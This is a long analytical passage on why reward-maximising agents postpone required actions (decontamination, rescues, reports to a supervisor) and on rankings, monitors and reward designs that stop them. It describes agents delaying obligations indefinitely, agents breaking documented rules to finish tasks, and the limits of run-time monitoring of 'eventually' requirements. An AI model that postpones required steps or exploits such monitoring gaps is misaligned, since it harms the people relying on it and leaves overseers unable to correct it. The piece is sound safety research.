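Some agents make the opposite mistake and finish a task when they should stop. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is complete, raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. Such an agent might also put off a check or a handover that interrupts its main task, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

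A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that distinguishes choosing to delay a required step from forgetting it or being unable to do it. It is therefore still unclear whether current agents postpone required steps because waiting increases their reward.

### An experiment that would isolate delay

Suppose an agent earns one point for each support request it answers and must file a report with a supervisor before the run ends. In one version of the experiment, filing the report always deducts five points. In the other, the deduction starts at five points and shrinks by 1% with each step. In both versions, the agent is promised a warning while there is still time to file. Waiting for the warning therefore never puts the report at risk, and in the second version waiting always reduces the deduction.

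The falling price gives the agent a reason to wait whether or not it discounts future reward. This is useful because it would be hard to establish whether a language model discounts. For a reinforcement learner with a known discount factor γ, the experimenter could also keep the price fixed and vary γ.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes intentions that are still pending, ready to act on, and already acted on. To find out why an agent doesn't file the report when it is pending and ready, an experimenter could copy the run at random steps and question the copies, so that the questions don't remind the original agent. The experimenter would ask one copy to list its outstanding duties and order another to file the report immediately.

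| Reason the report is missing | Copy lists the report | Copy files it when ordered | Original waits longer if the price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No | Yes | No |
| Inability | Yes | No | No |
| Delay to save points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The measure of delay would be the chance, at each step, that an agent which hasn't yet filed the report files it. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses a similar measure for a version of the marshmallow test, in which the experimenters want the agent to wait. Over 19,200 runs of 19 simulated minutes, the chance of acting varied strongly with time, and the odds of acting were about 22% lower for isolated agents than for agents whose behaviour was broadcast to others. A single average could hide when an agent acts, so the support-request experiment should compare the two prices step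 by step.

The experiment needn't be large. If agents file the report with probability 0.02 per step at the fixed price and 0.01 at the falling price, about 13% of the first group and 37% of the second will not have filed it after a hundred steps. Around 50 runs at each price would detect a difference of that size four times out of five.

The warning before the end would show whether an agent that had delayed still met its obligation when little time was left. The copies could also say when they planned to file the report. A fixed date would suggest a finite delay, while a date that moved one step later at every step would suggest the replanning problem.

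## Why is postponement seldom acceptable in practice?

In the laboratory example, Hahn and colleagues reward the robot for its visits partly because, without that reward, the only near-optimal strategies put off decontamination to avoid the fees. They call such strategies "seldom practically satisfactory" but don't say why. An argument for their view could rest on four premises:

1. Delay does harm that the requirement and the reward leave out.
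2. The agent may stop working before it acts.
3. Nobody can tell from its record whether it will ever act.
4. A small mistake in its model of the world can cost it the chance to act.

### Harm that the score leaves out

The two-action agent loses less reward the longer it waits, but the delay may affect people its reward doesn't account for. Suppose the contaminated robot has a 0.1% chance of spoiling a sample at each step. Over a 917-step wait, the probability that it spoils at least one is 1 − 0.999⁹¹⁷ ≈ 0.60. Spoiled samples don't lower its reward, and a visit at step 918 satisfies "eventually decontaminate" as fully as a visit at step 1.

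The delay seems to be the designer's fault, since a designer who minds delay can penalise the agent for waiting or set a deadline, and an agent told only to act "eventually" has done what it was told. But that doesn't make the outcome any better for whoever needed the samples.

Designers may also have good reasons for not setting a date. In LTL they can require an action within a hundred steps, but they can't require a limit on the wait without choosing the number. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) describes an extension, Prompt-LTL, that adds an operator for this. It also points out that nobody can guarantee promptness in general if other processes can hold a process up for an unlimited time. A robot that shares its station with others may therefore be unable to guarantee any date, although it could still join the queue at once. The designer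 wants the robot to go as soon as it reasonably can, a requirement that neither "eventually" nor a date expresses.

### Rescuing someone who can't drown

Some obligations aren't urgent. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a bridge. People sometimes fall into the river, and in many of the test settings they drown after 15 steps. In another version, they can't climb out but don't drown. The robot still has a duty to pull them out, but Dargasz says this duty is not time-sensitive.

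Safety constraints alone can't enforce a duty to rescue that has no deadline. A shield, a common way to enforce such constraints, blocks any action that might break one. It can stop the robot from pushing someone off the bridge. But if the person in the water can't drown, the robot can make another delivery at every step and still rescue them later. No finite sequence of steps breaks the duty, so the shield blocks none of these deliveries.

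Dargasz distinguishes three duties that a person in the water might create:

- To rescue them as quickly as possible is an optimisation task.
- To rescue them before they drown is a safety property.
- To rescue them eventually is a liveness property.

A robot that recognised only the duty to prevent drowning would have no reason to help someone who couldn't drown. A robot that always hurried would meet all three duties, but it might knock someone else off the bridge. Dargasz therefore suggests that future work have the robot put preventing drowning first, not pushing anyone second, and speed third. It could then wait for the bridge to clear if it had time.

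Dargasz holds that an earlier rescue is morally better than a later one, so it matters how long the person spends in the water, even though the duty isn't time-critical, in that no particular moment turns delay into failure. If a rescue loses the robot 1 in delivery reward and γ = 0.99, the robot must leave the person there for at least 459 steps to come within 0.01 of the best score. Nobody drowns and the robot fulfils its obligation, but few people would call this satisfactory.

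Even if allowing harm is less bad than causing it, as many people believe, that wouldn't justify the robot in delaying a rescue when the delay serves no other duty. Dargasz notes that philosophers disagree about whether the distinction matters morally. If it does, it could affect how the duty to rescue ranks against other duties. It still wouldn't excuse the contaminated robot, which causes harm by continuing to work.

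### The agent may not last that long

The claim that a policy almost surely meets its obligation assumes that the agent runs forever. Real agents break down, and people switch them off or replace them. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of ending after each step, so it lasts a thousand steps on average, but its model leaves this out. If it chooses b at the first step, it always meets an obligation to choose b once. The table gives the probability that it meets this obligation under the near-optimal policies from the second section, with γ = 0.99 and the shortest wait that each tolerance allows.

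| Tolerance ε | Waits, then chooses b once | Waits, then switches to b for good | Memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

If the agent never ended, every entry would be 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, the memoryless policy has a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing b at each step and about a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending, so the agent ends before choosing b about ten times in eleven. A stricter tolerance brings the agent's score closer to the ceiling but makes the agent less likely to meet its obligation.

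A replacement could take over the obligation. But if each successor starts its own 917-step wait, it too has only a 40% chance of finishing, and the chance that five agents in a row fail is about 8%.

### Does the discount factor already allow for this?

Someone might reply that discounting already accounts for the risk of ending. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) explains this idea. Suppose a process doesn't discount but ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. It reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected value of a reward at that step is γᵗ times its size, as under discounting. On this reading, an agent with γ = 0.99 would have a 1% chance of ending at each step and weigh that chance correctly.

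In the two-action example, this reading makes the problem worse. A b planned for after 459 a's loses only 0.01 in expected reward because the agent has only a 1% chance of lasting long enough to choose it. Something similar holds for every policy:

1. Each b loses the agent 1 if it is still running and nothing if it isn't.
2. A policy's shortfall from the ceiling of 100 is therefore the expected number of b's that the agent carries out.
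3. The probability that it carries out at least one can't be greater than that expected number.

If a policy scores within 0.01 of the ceiling, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever meeting its obligation. The policy still scores well because meeting the obligation earns no reward.

The survival reading works much better when the agent earns its reward by meeting the obligation. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that an agent which maximises a discounted reward for reaching a target also maximises its probability of reaching it before the process ends at a random time. Such an agent has a reason to hurry. The two-action agent has an incentive to delay, because it loses no reward if it never chooses b.

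Requiring the agent to meet the obligation almost surely (with probability 1) does not help either if the designer checks this in a model where the agent runs forever. If the model includes the possibility that the agent stops running, every delay lowers the probability of compliance, as it did when the decontamination station could close permanently.

The values of γ that designers use are also poor estimates of survival. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a machine that acts once an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Its survival probability per step is about 0.999998, whereas a machine with γ = 0.99 would last about four days on average. With the more realistic figure, the machine would have to put off a single b for about 258 years to come within 0.01 of its ceiling, and would have a 1% chance of still running by then. (The ceiling is about 491,000, so a designer could easily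 accept a loss of 1 and let the machine act at once. The score would still favour waiting.)

A constant γ is a crude model of survival. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that it may be inaccurate when the agent's state or actions affect when the process ends. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the chance that the agent is stopped depends on the costs it has accumulated. The same may be true of a contaminated robot if each sample it spoils makes its operators more likely to switch it off.

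### What an overseer can tell from the record

An agent that will switch to b at step 918 leaves the same record for the first 917 steps as one that will choose a forever. An overseer who sees only the record has no obvious moment to step in, because acting early may interrupt an agent that was about to comply, while waiting gives more time to one that never will.

A record can confirm "eventually b" but can never refute it. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show that a record can neither confirm nor refute "acknowledge every request eventually", because a future request may go unanswered and a pending one may still be answered. They conclude that no run-time monitor will be useful for that requirement. The same is true of "choose b infinitely often", although a monitor can confirm "choose b at least i times" for any fixed i.

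This affects many requirements that people write in practice. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a test in which an ordinary monitor could never reach a verdict on 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of software specifications.

Fischer also offers the best objection to this premise, which is that an overseer may not need proof. His monitor assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain (an MDP with no choices left to make), that it can see every state, and that it knows a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. It works as follows:

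1. It builds a chain from the states and transitions it has seen so far, with probabilities that match their frequencies.
2. In this chain, the run meets the requirement with probability 0 or 1, which gives the monitor its verdict.
3. It compares how likely this chain was to produce the record with how likely any chain with the opposite verdict was to produce it. A lower bound on that ratio is its confidence.

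The verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and from then on the confidence grows without limit. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) describes a related method, which keeps aborting runs that look unlikely to meet the requirement until the system produces one that does.

Such a monitor would help with the memoryless policy, but slowly. Suppose the overseer knows that the agent chooses b at each step with a fixed probability that is either zero or at least 0.0001. After n choices of a and none of b, the likelihood ratio in favour of "never" is at least 1/0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 100 to 1 after about 46,000 steps. An agent that chooses b with probability 0.0001 would usually have chosen it long before then.

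The monitor can be badly wrong about an agent with a hidden counter. If the lower bound is 0.01, then after 917 a's the ratio is about 10,000 to 1 in favour of "never", yet the agent chooses b at the next step. The monitor's assumptions fail because it doesn't observe the counter, which is part of the agent's state. An overseer who could read the counter and the policy wouldn't need statistics to predict when the agent will choose b.

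Statistical monitoring therefore weakens this premise but does not remove it. An overseer can collect evidence about an agent that waits, but if the agent has to choose b only once and does so promptly, the overseer has proof straight away.

### A small mistake can close the door

An agent that waits also relies on its model for longer, and a small error in that model that barely changes the agent's discounted reward can still determine whether it meets its obligation. Alur and colleagues give an example in which a policy satisfies a safety requirement with probability 1 in the estimated model but with probability 0 in the real one.

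Delay can cause the same collapse for "eventually". Suppose the robot's model has the decontamination station always open, but the station actually closes for good with probability 0.0001 at each step. A robot that goes at once is unaffected. One that waits 917 steps finds the station open with probability 0.91, and one that goes with probability 0.0001 at each step arrives in time with probability of only about 0.5. However small the model's error, a strict enough tolerance makes the wait so long that the robot will almost certainly arrive too late.

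Acting promptly protects against this error for only some obligations. If the robot has to decontaminate infinitely often, every policy will fail because the station eventually closes, although a prompt robot will have made more visits by then.

A designer can plan for such errors. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) replace the single set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones. They check whether the agent can meet its obligation with probability 1 even under the worst of them. Their algorithms handle standard examples with thousands of states.

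If the designer allows for a closing probability between 0 and 0.0001, going at once is the only policy that passes this test, because the station could close during even one step of delay. But if the designer assumes that the station can't close, any finite wait passes. The method therefore protects the robot only from errors that the designer has included.

### When waiting is reasonable

An agent need not always act at once. If the station's fee falls from 10 to 2 at night, a robot that is harming nobody may as well wait until then. An agent may also learn something by waiting, such as which of two stations has the shorter queue. On the bridge, waiting one step may save someone from being pushed into the river, and Dargasz suggests that the robot wait only if it can still expect to reach the drowning person in time.

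In these cases, the reason for waiting ends when night comes, the queues are known or the bridge is clear. The two-action agent always has a reason to wait longer, because each extra step reduces its loss from a single b by another 1%.

That saving could be real if the discount factor reflected the time value of money, since people who pay a bill later can earn interest in the meantime. But at 5% a year, putting off a $10 fee for 917 hours (about 38 days) saves about five cents, and the robot stays contaminated throughout.

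With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the same delay appears to save almost the whole $10. Few designers can mean this literally. Reinhardt and colleagues note that people sometimes introduce discounting just to keep an infinite sum finite, and Dargasz recommends a value such as 0.99 for technical reasons. An agent that postpones its obligation because of such a discount factor may be saving something that not even its designer values.

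## Does ranking the obligation above reward stop the delay?

Ranking the obligation above reward doesn't stop the delay. It stops the agent from accepting a lower chance of meeting the obligation in exchange for any amount of reward, but an agent that can always act later keeps its full chance of meeting the obligation while it waits.

Mathematicians call this kind of ranking lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The agent first maximises its probability of meeting the obligation, then maximises reward among the policies that achieve the highest probability. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) defines the order for lists of goals of any length, where each goal is to reach certain states or to stay within them.

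In the two-action example with a single b, we can write each policy as the pair (probability of meeting the obligation, discounted value at γ = 0.99). "Always a" is (0, 100), "b first, then a forever" is (1, 99), and "459 a's, then b, then a forever" is (1, 99.99). The dictionary order ranks "always a" last, as the designer wants, but ranks the policy that waits above the one that acts at once. The least upper bound is (1, 100), which no policy reaches.

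### What the ranking is good for

Ranking the obligation above reward works well against risky shortcuts. Hahn and colleagues' paper on reward machines describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D, and earns a reward for each complete round. An electrical wire dangles across the path from A to B. The robot can reach B the long way, through D and C, or try to fix the wire, which has a 1/5 chance of disabling the robot.

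Suppose walking between neighbouring rooms takes six steps and each round earns 1. A round takes 24 steps if the robot has fixed the wire and 36 if it goes the long way. At γ = 0.99, fixing the wire is worth 0.8 × 3.67 ≈ 2.93 and the long way is worth 2.29, so a robot that maximises discounted reward gambles on the wire. A more patient robot would too, because an 80% chance of a round every 24 steps is better than a certain round every 36.

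Ranking the obligation first rules out the gamble, because the gamble lowers the probability of patrolling forever from 1 to 0.8. The robot that Hahn and colleagues trained under this ranking took the long way.

The robot also doesn't delay here, but the ranking isn't the reason. Unlike the two-action agent, which earns its reward by doing something other than what is required, the robot earns its reward by completing rounds. Once it has given up the gamble, the required action is therefore also the one that earns the most reward.

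### The recipe produces a policy that waits

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, Hahn and colleagues compute a near-optimal policy as follows:

1. Pair each state of the MDP with a state of the automaton that checks the obligation.
2. Delete every state from which the agent can't reach an accepting transition, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, then every state with no actions left. Repeat until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the agent can meet the obligation almost surely.
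3. For the deleted states, compute the best achievable probability of meeting the obligation. This takes a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities.
4. Remove every action that would lower the probability of meeting the obligation.
5. Use a second linear program to find the policy with the highest discounted reward among the actions that remain.
6. Follow that policy for a while, then switch to one that meets the obligation.

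In the version of the two-action example with a third action, c, choosing c gives a reward of 2 per step but leaves c as the only action available from then on. The agent must choose b infinitely often. After c, it can never reach an accepting transition, so the recipe deletes c but keeps a and b, because neither of those lowers the probability of meeting the obligation.

The second linear program then finds the smallest V that satisfies both V ≥ 1 + 0.99V (for action a) and V ≥ 0.99V (for action b). This is V = 100, which only a achieves. So after five of its six stages, the recipe has produced the policy "always a", which is certain to break the obligation. The agent meets its obligation only because of the switch at the end, and the designer's tolerance determines when the switch happens.

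Hahn and colleagues offer two ways to switch. One is to wait until the remaining reward is negligible, which takes the 917 steps calculated earlier for a tolerance of 0.01. The other is to switch permanently with a small fixed probability p at each step. The value V of the second policy satisfies V = (1 − p)(1 + 0.99V), so it falls short of 100 by 100p/(0.01 + 0.99p). For small p this is about 10,000p, so a shortfall of 0.01 requires p to be about one in a million, as mentioned earlier.

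The table shows what different values of p would mean. Its last column assumes, as in the previous section, that the agent has a 0.1% chance of ending after each step.

| Chance of switching per step | Discounted value | Average step of the first b | Chance of choosing b before the agent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49.75 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.90 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.01 | 10,000 | 9% |
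| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The random switch has the advantage that the agent needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has switched. If a reboot erases that bit, the agent goes back to choosing *a* but will almost surely switch again, whereas regular reboots can stop an agent with a counter from ever switching.

### Learning the two parts separately

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't follow this recipe. Hahn and colleagues therefore convert the ranked problem into an ordinary one, with a single total reward, that a standard learning algorithm can solve. They split each training run into two phases, which we can call earning and fulfilment:

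- In the earning phase, the agent collects its usual reward. After each step it stays in this phase with probability γ and otherwise moves to the fulfilment phase for good.
- In the fulfilment phase, it collects no ordinary reward. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent then receives a payment f.

The agent is still in the earning phase at step t with probability γᵗ, so its expected total from that phase equals its discounted reward. The fulfilment phase uses the ζ construction from the section on near-optimal scores. When ζ is close enough to 1, an agent that acts optimally in this phase has an expected total of about f times the highest probability of meeting the obligation.

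(The formal definition in the paper has the phase probabilities the wrong way round, so that the agent stays with probability 1 − γ and moves on with probability γ. With γ = 0.99, the earning phase would then last about one step and "always a" would earn about 1 instead of 100. The same slip appears in the published conference version, although the caption and labels of its diagram give the probabilities that match discounting.)

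The bonus f for meeting the obligation replaces the ranking. If f is too small, the agent will accept a lower probability of meeting the obligation in exchange for more of the other reward. For a patrol robot that starts beside the wire, fixing the wire is worth 2.93 + 0.8f and taking the long way is worth 2.29 + f, so the robot takes the long way, as required, only if f is above about 3.2.

In general, f must exceed the difference in reward between two policies divided by the difference in their probabilities of success. If the policies differ by 100 in reward and by one in a million in probability, f must exceed 100 million. Hahn and colleagues prove that a large enough f always exists, but a designer who doesn't know the MDP can't calculate it.

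Increasing f does not reduce the delay. In the two-action example, the agent learns to choose a throughout the earning phase and b throughout the fulfilment phase, for a total of 100 + f, whether f is 10 or 10 million. Choosing b during the earning phase would lose reward without making fulfilment any more likely.

Training produces one policy for earning and one for fulfilment, but doesn't determine how long the agent should wait before switching between them. The designer picks a tolerance afterwards and uses it to work out when to switch. During training, the phases change at random, after 100 steps on average. If the designer kept that random switch after training, the agent would choose its first b after about 100 steps, but its discounted value would be only about 50.

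### What the experiments tested

Hahn and colleagues tested the method on nine cases, which had 6 to 1,254 states after pairing the MDP with the automaton. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Training took from 0.3 seconds to just under three minutes.

The cases included the office patrol, with 876 states, and an office robot that had to deliver both mail and coffee. The robot could collect them in either order, but it earned more by getting the mail first because the coffee then didn't go cold. In another case, the agent received advances in return for promising to meet an obligation.

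In each case, the values of the learned policy matched those from the linear programs, which is good evidence that the conversion works on small problems. But the parameters needed adjusting. The payment f was 10 in most cases, 100 in two and 500 in another. It isn't clear how a designer would choose f without the linear programs, which require the transition probabilities.

The patrol used f = 10, which is above the 3.2 in the simplified calculation here but far below the roughly 500 that the general proof would suggest for a probability gap of 0.2.

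The experiments check the values of the two learned policies before anyone has chosen when to switch, so they don't measure how long an agent waits before it meets its obligation. Even if the values match perfectly, the agent could wait any length of time.

### Changing what comes second

Since the delay comes from maximising discounted reward as the second priority, a designer might choose a different second priority. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, rank long-run average reward second. In their example, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one place but must visit another infinitely often, and each round trip takes two steps without reward. An agent that collects reward for k steps between visits averages k/(k + 2) per step. To come within 0.01 of the maximum, it needs to stay for only 198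 steps at a time.

A best policy also exists, but its visits become ever rarer, like the b's with doubling gaps described earlier.

For learning, Kazemi and colleagues use a kind of random inspection. At each step, with probability β, the agent must show that it can still take an accepting transition. Until it does, it earns less per step than it could anywhere else, so it has a reason to respond quickly. In the two-action example, it would choose a until the next inspection, choose b immediately, and then return to a. Inspections come every 1/β steps on average, so β determines the average wait, but the designer still has to choose a small β to get close to the maximum reward.

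The experiments covered seven cases with up to 28 states before pairing. The agents met their obligations with probability 1 in every case, and in six the average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum. The reported average for the two-place example is 0.999. The default β of 0.05 can't have produced this, because it would mean a call about every 20 steps, and the two unrewarded steps for each visit would limit the average to about 20/22 ≈ 0.91. That example presumably used a smaller β.

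Kazemi and colleagues also make the learned policy exactly optimal by letting β shrink towards zero over time. Their theorem allows any sequence that tends to zero, but some shrink too fast. If β starts at 1/2 and halves at every step, the expected total number of calls is at most one. The calls almost surely stop eventually, and the agent then stays where it earns reward and breaks its obligation. If β is 1/(t + 1) at step t, the calls never stop, but the expected number in the first million steps is only about 13.

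Another option is to rank speed second. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) consider a robot crossing a frozen lake, where it may slip sideways into a hole. They ran Storm, a widely used verification program, to find a policy with the highest chance of reaching the target. Storm's policy took 345 steps on average, although another policy with the same chance of success took 34. Reward played no part in the delay, which arose because Storm was not set to minimise steps.

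Busatto-Gaston and colleagues first remove the actions that lower the chance of success, much as Hahn and colleagues do. They note that this is enough for safety requirements, because every policy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal. When the requirement is to reach a target, a policy can use only these actions and still make no progress, for example by choosing action a forever. So they next minimise the expected number of steps, counting only the runs that reach the target, because a robot stuck in a hole would otherwise make the average infinite.

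Ranking the obligation first, speed second and reward third stops the delay. If the two-action agent has to choose b once, its best policy under this ranking is to choose b at the first step and a forever after, which is worth 99.

The agent can lose much more reward in other cases, because it would give up any amount to arrive one step sooner. It would pay a fee of 10 at the nearest decontamination station even if a station one step further away charged 2. If it had to choose b infinitely often and always minimised the time to the next b, it would choose b at every step and earn 0. A designer who cares about both speed and reward has to specify how much reward a step of delay is worth, which a ranking cannot express.

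### Promises with no due date

In their paper on decision processes, Hahn and colleagues let the agent take on obligations by making promises about its future behaviour, called lookaheads. The agent may make a promise with each action, and its reward and the transition probabilities can depend on what it promises. A policy is valid if it almost surely keeps every promise.

Suppose choosing a gives a reward of 1, or 2 if the agent also promises to choose b at some later step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never promises can get a return of 100. If it instead chooses a with a promise at each of the first thousand steps, then b once, then a without promises, it gets about 199.996. Choosing b once keeps all thousand promises. As before, the agent can do slightly better by making one more promise and choosing b one step later, so there is no best valid policy.

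One b is enough for any number of outstanding promises because the checks on them can be merged. Hahn and colleagues build an automaton that opens a new check for every promise. Two checks in the same state must have the same outcome from then on, so the automaton can treat them as one, and the number of checks it has to track stays limited however many promises the agent makes. A finite automaton couldn't require a separate b for every promise, because it would have to count an unlimited number of unfulfilled promises.

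They then convert this into an automaton of the kind used for recurrence objectives. For promises to do something eventually, the automaton keeps a list of promises to fulfil. When the agent has fulfilled everything on the list, the automaton takes an accepting transition and starts a new list with any promises made in the meantime. The agent keeps all its promises exactly when it clears the list infinitely often, but the automaton doesn't limit how long the agent can take to clear each list.

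This gives the same ranked problem as before, with promises first and discounted reward second. It therefore has the same near-optimal policies, in which the agent pursues reward and only later switches to keeping its promises.

As the second section explained, giving a broken promise the worst possible payoff rules out "always a" but doesn't favour an early b over a late one. An overseer also couldn't impose this penalty on a running agent that has promised to choose b eventually, because there is no step at which the agent has definitely broken its promise.

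### How much it costs to check promises

Hahn and colleagues prove that the time needed to find a near-optimal policy is polynomial in the size of the MDP and exponential in the size of the automaton that describes the promises. If an LTL formula describes the promises instead, the time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also show that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. If an agent is offered a reward of 1 at the start for promising to satisfy a formula, finding the best policy also settles whether the agent can satisfy that formula almost surely, and that problem was already known to be this hard.

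One experiment tested whether the worst case is common by trying to build an automaton for each of 10,000 random LTL formulas, with a limit of 600 seconds per formula. All but 53 attempts succeeded. The automata had about 48,000 states on average before simplification and seven after it. The largest shrank from about 25 million states to 60 in four and a half minutes.

Random formulas may not resemble the promises that designers would write, but the result suggests that size alone needn't rule out the method. The test covers only the construction of automata. For the laboratory robot, Hahn and colleagues also computed a complete policy, which took 20 minutes. They avoided postponement in that case by adding a reward for the robot's visits, which the next section discusses.

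### Ulysses without a date

Hahn and colleagues suggest using reward machines to model Ulysses contracts, in which an agent restricts its own tempting future choices. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens safely. The rewards represent the temptations, and the contract is the requirement to visit certain states infinitely often.

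The comparison fits some obligations better than others. The ropes enforce a safety property because Ulysses can't leave the mast while the Sirens are singing, and any attempt fails immediately. The ranking protects the agent from action c, and the patrol robot from the wire, in much the same way, by removing the tempting action. But it removes nothing when the agent only has to choose between a and b, because its future self can choose a at step 1,000 and again at step 1,000,000 without breaking the contract.

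The contract rules out "always a", which reward alone would favour. But it applies to complete policies, so it binds only an agent that sticks to the policy it has chosen. At every step, the replanning agent described earlier adopts a plan that honours the contract, yet it never chooses b.

Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him if he begged to be released. The agent would need something similar, such as a separate controller that switches it to b at step 918 regardless of what it prefers by then. But that deadline would come from the designer's tolerance of 0.01, and a controller set for step 1,000,000 would satisfy the contract just as well.

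## How can rewards make prompt fulfilment the best policy?

If an agent can always still meet its obligation, there is a best policy among those that meet it if and only if some policy that maximises reward overall also meets it. A designer can therefore end the delay by changing the rewards so that acting promptly earns the most.

### The laboratory robot

The robot from the first section has to keep visiting two laboratories, one clean and one dirty. After passing through the dirty area, it must decontaminate before it can enter the clean laboratory again. One decontamination station lies on the shortest route, while the other charges less but requires a detour. Hahn and colleagues also give the robot a reward ρ for each visit to the dirty laboratory if it has just come from the clean one.

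The robot is already required to visit both laboratories infinitely often, but without this reward it does better by postponing its rounds. Suppose a round takes 20 steps, γ is 0.99, and the contaminated robot is at the station on the shortest route, where each decontamination incurs a penalty of 3. Without ρ, starting its rounds now and continuing them forever gives a total discounted penalty of 3/(1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 16.5. Never decontaminating incurs no penalty, and to get within 0.01 of that, the robot has to wait 737 steps before it starts.

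Now let ρ be 10, and let the robot collect it ten steps after paying the fee. Each round is then worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰ − 3 ≈ 6.04 at the moment of payment, and all the rounds together are worth about 33.2. Each step of delay multiplies this total by 0.99, and the first step alone loses about 0.33, so the robot does best by paying at once.

In general, let the fee be f, let the reward come m steps after it, and let a round take L steps. The rounds are then worth

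V = (γᵐρ − f)/(1 − γᴸ),

and starting them n steps later is worth γⁿV. If V is positive, delay shrinks a gain, and if V is negative, delay shrinks a loss. Prompt payment is therefore best exactly when γᵐρ is greater than f. With m = 10 and γ = 0.99, ρ must exceed about 1.11f. If the reward comes a hundred steps after the fee, it must exceed about 2.73f.

Hahn and colleagues require only that both fees be smaller than ρ, which is not quite enough. If the fee is 3 and ρ is 3.2, a reward ten steps away is worth only 2.89 when the robot pays the fee. The robot therefore loses a little on every round and does better by postponing them all.

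The rewards also determine which station the robot should use. Suppose the cheaper station charges 2, while the one on the shortest route charges 3. If the detour to the cheaper station adds two steps to each round, one before the fee and one after, the rounds are worth 34.7 and the detour is worthwhile. If it adds four steps, the rounds are worth 31.4, and the robot does better to take the shortest route and pay 3.

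Hahn and colleagues write that their formulation of the problem helps to prevent postponement. That seems right, but the promise isn't what prevents it, since their own version of the two-action example has a promise and no best policy. The promise keeps the robot from taking a gamble. One door of the clean laboratory has a "zapper" that the robot must disable the first time it goes through. If it succeeds, it gets a shorter route and more frequent rewards, but if it fails, it can't complete its task. A larger ρ makes this gamble more attractive, so the reward that ends the delay also makes the promise more necessary.

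### Stopping the robot from farming the reward

The condition that the robot has been in the clean laboratory, and has not been in the dirty one since, is called a guard.

Without the guard, the robot could step in and out of the dirty laboratory and collect ρ at every second step, for a total of about 50ρ, without ever decontaminating. Its promise would still oblige it to return to the clean laboratory eventually, but it would put the trip off because it would lose reward by returning, like the boat that circles in the lagoon even though it has to finish the race at some point. With the guard, the robot can't earn another ρ until it has returned to the clean laboratory, which means decontaminating and losing reward each time.

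A guard also helps in the two-action example. Suppose the agent must choose b infinitely often, and the designer adds a bonus for each b. If the bonus is below 1, b still earns less reward than a, and the agent postpones it as before. If the bonus is 2, the agent chooses b at every step and never does the work that a stands for. But if a guard grants the bonus of 2 only when the agent has chosen a at least nine times since its last b, the agent's best policy is to choose b at every tenth step, because b earns more than a only when the bonus is available.

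### Charging for the wait

A designer can penalise the agent for every step until it acts, instead of rewarding the act. Hahn and colleagues' robot faces a similar penalty. It must return to its starting location only finitely many times, and it loses a small amount of reward whenever it is there, so it has no reason to put off its last visit.

Suppose an act loses the agent c whenever it happens, and the agent also loses w at each step before it acts. One more step of waiting loses w now. It also reduces the loss from the act from c to γc, which saves (1 − γ)c. Acting now is therefore best when

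w > (1 − γ)c.

For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the charge only has to exceed 0.01. The table gives the agent's total loss for different charges.

| Charge per step | Act at once | Act after 100 steps | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.63 | 2 |

A more patient agent needs a smaller penalty for delay. For c = 1, the threshold is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. The threshold is above zero for every γ below 1, so greater patience without a penalty never makes prompt fulfilment the best policy. Without a penalty, the near-optimal policies also wait longer as γ rises.

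Once the charge is above the threshold, acting now is best at every step. A robot that reboots and loses count will still go straight to the station, and so will an agent that replans at every step. The agent only has to remember whether it has already acted.

A charge just above the threshold does not guarantee that a near-optimal agent will act at once. At w = 0.011, a policy that waits ten steps is still within 0.01 of the best value. A deterministic policy within 0.01 of the best value is certain to act at once only if a single step of delay loses more than 0.01, so w must exceed 0.02. This improves on the original problem, where a tolerance of 0.01 forced the agent to wait.

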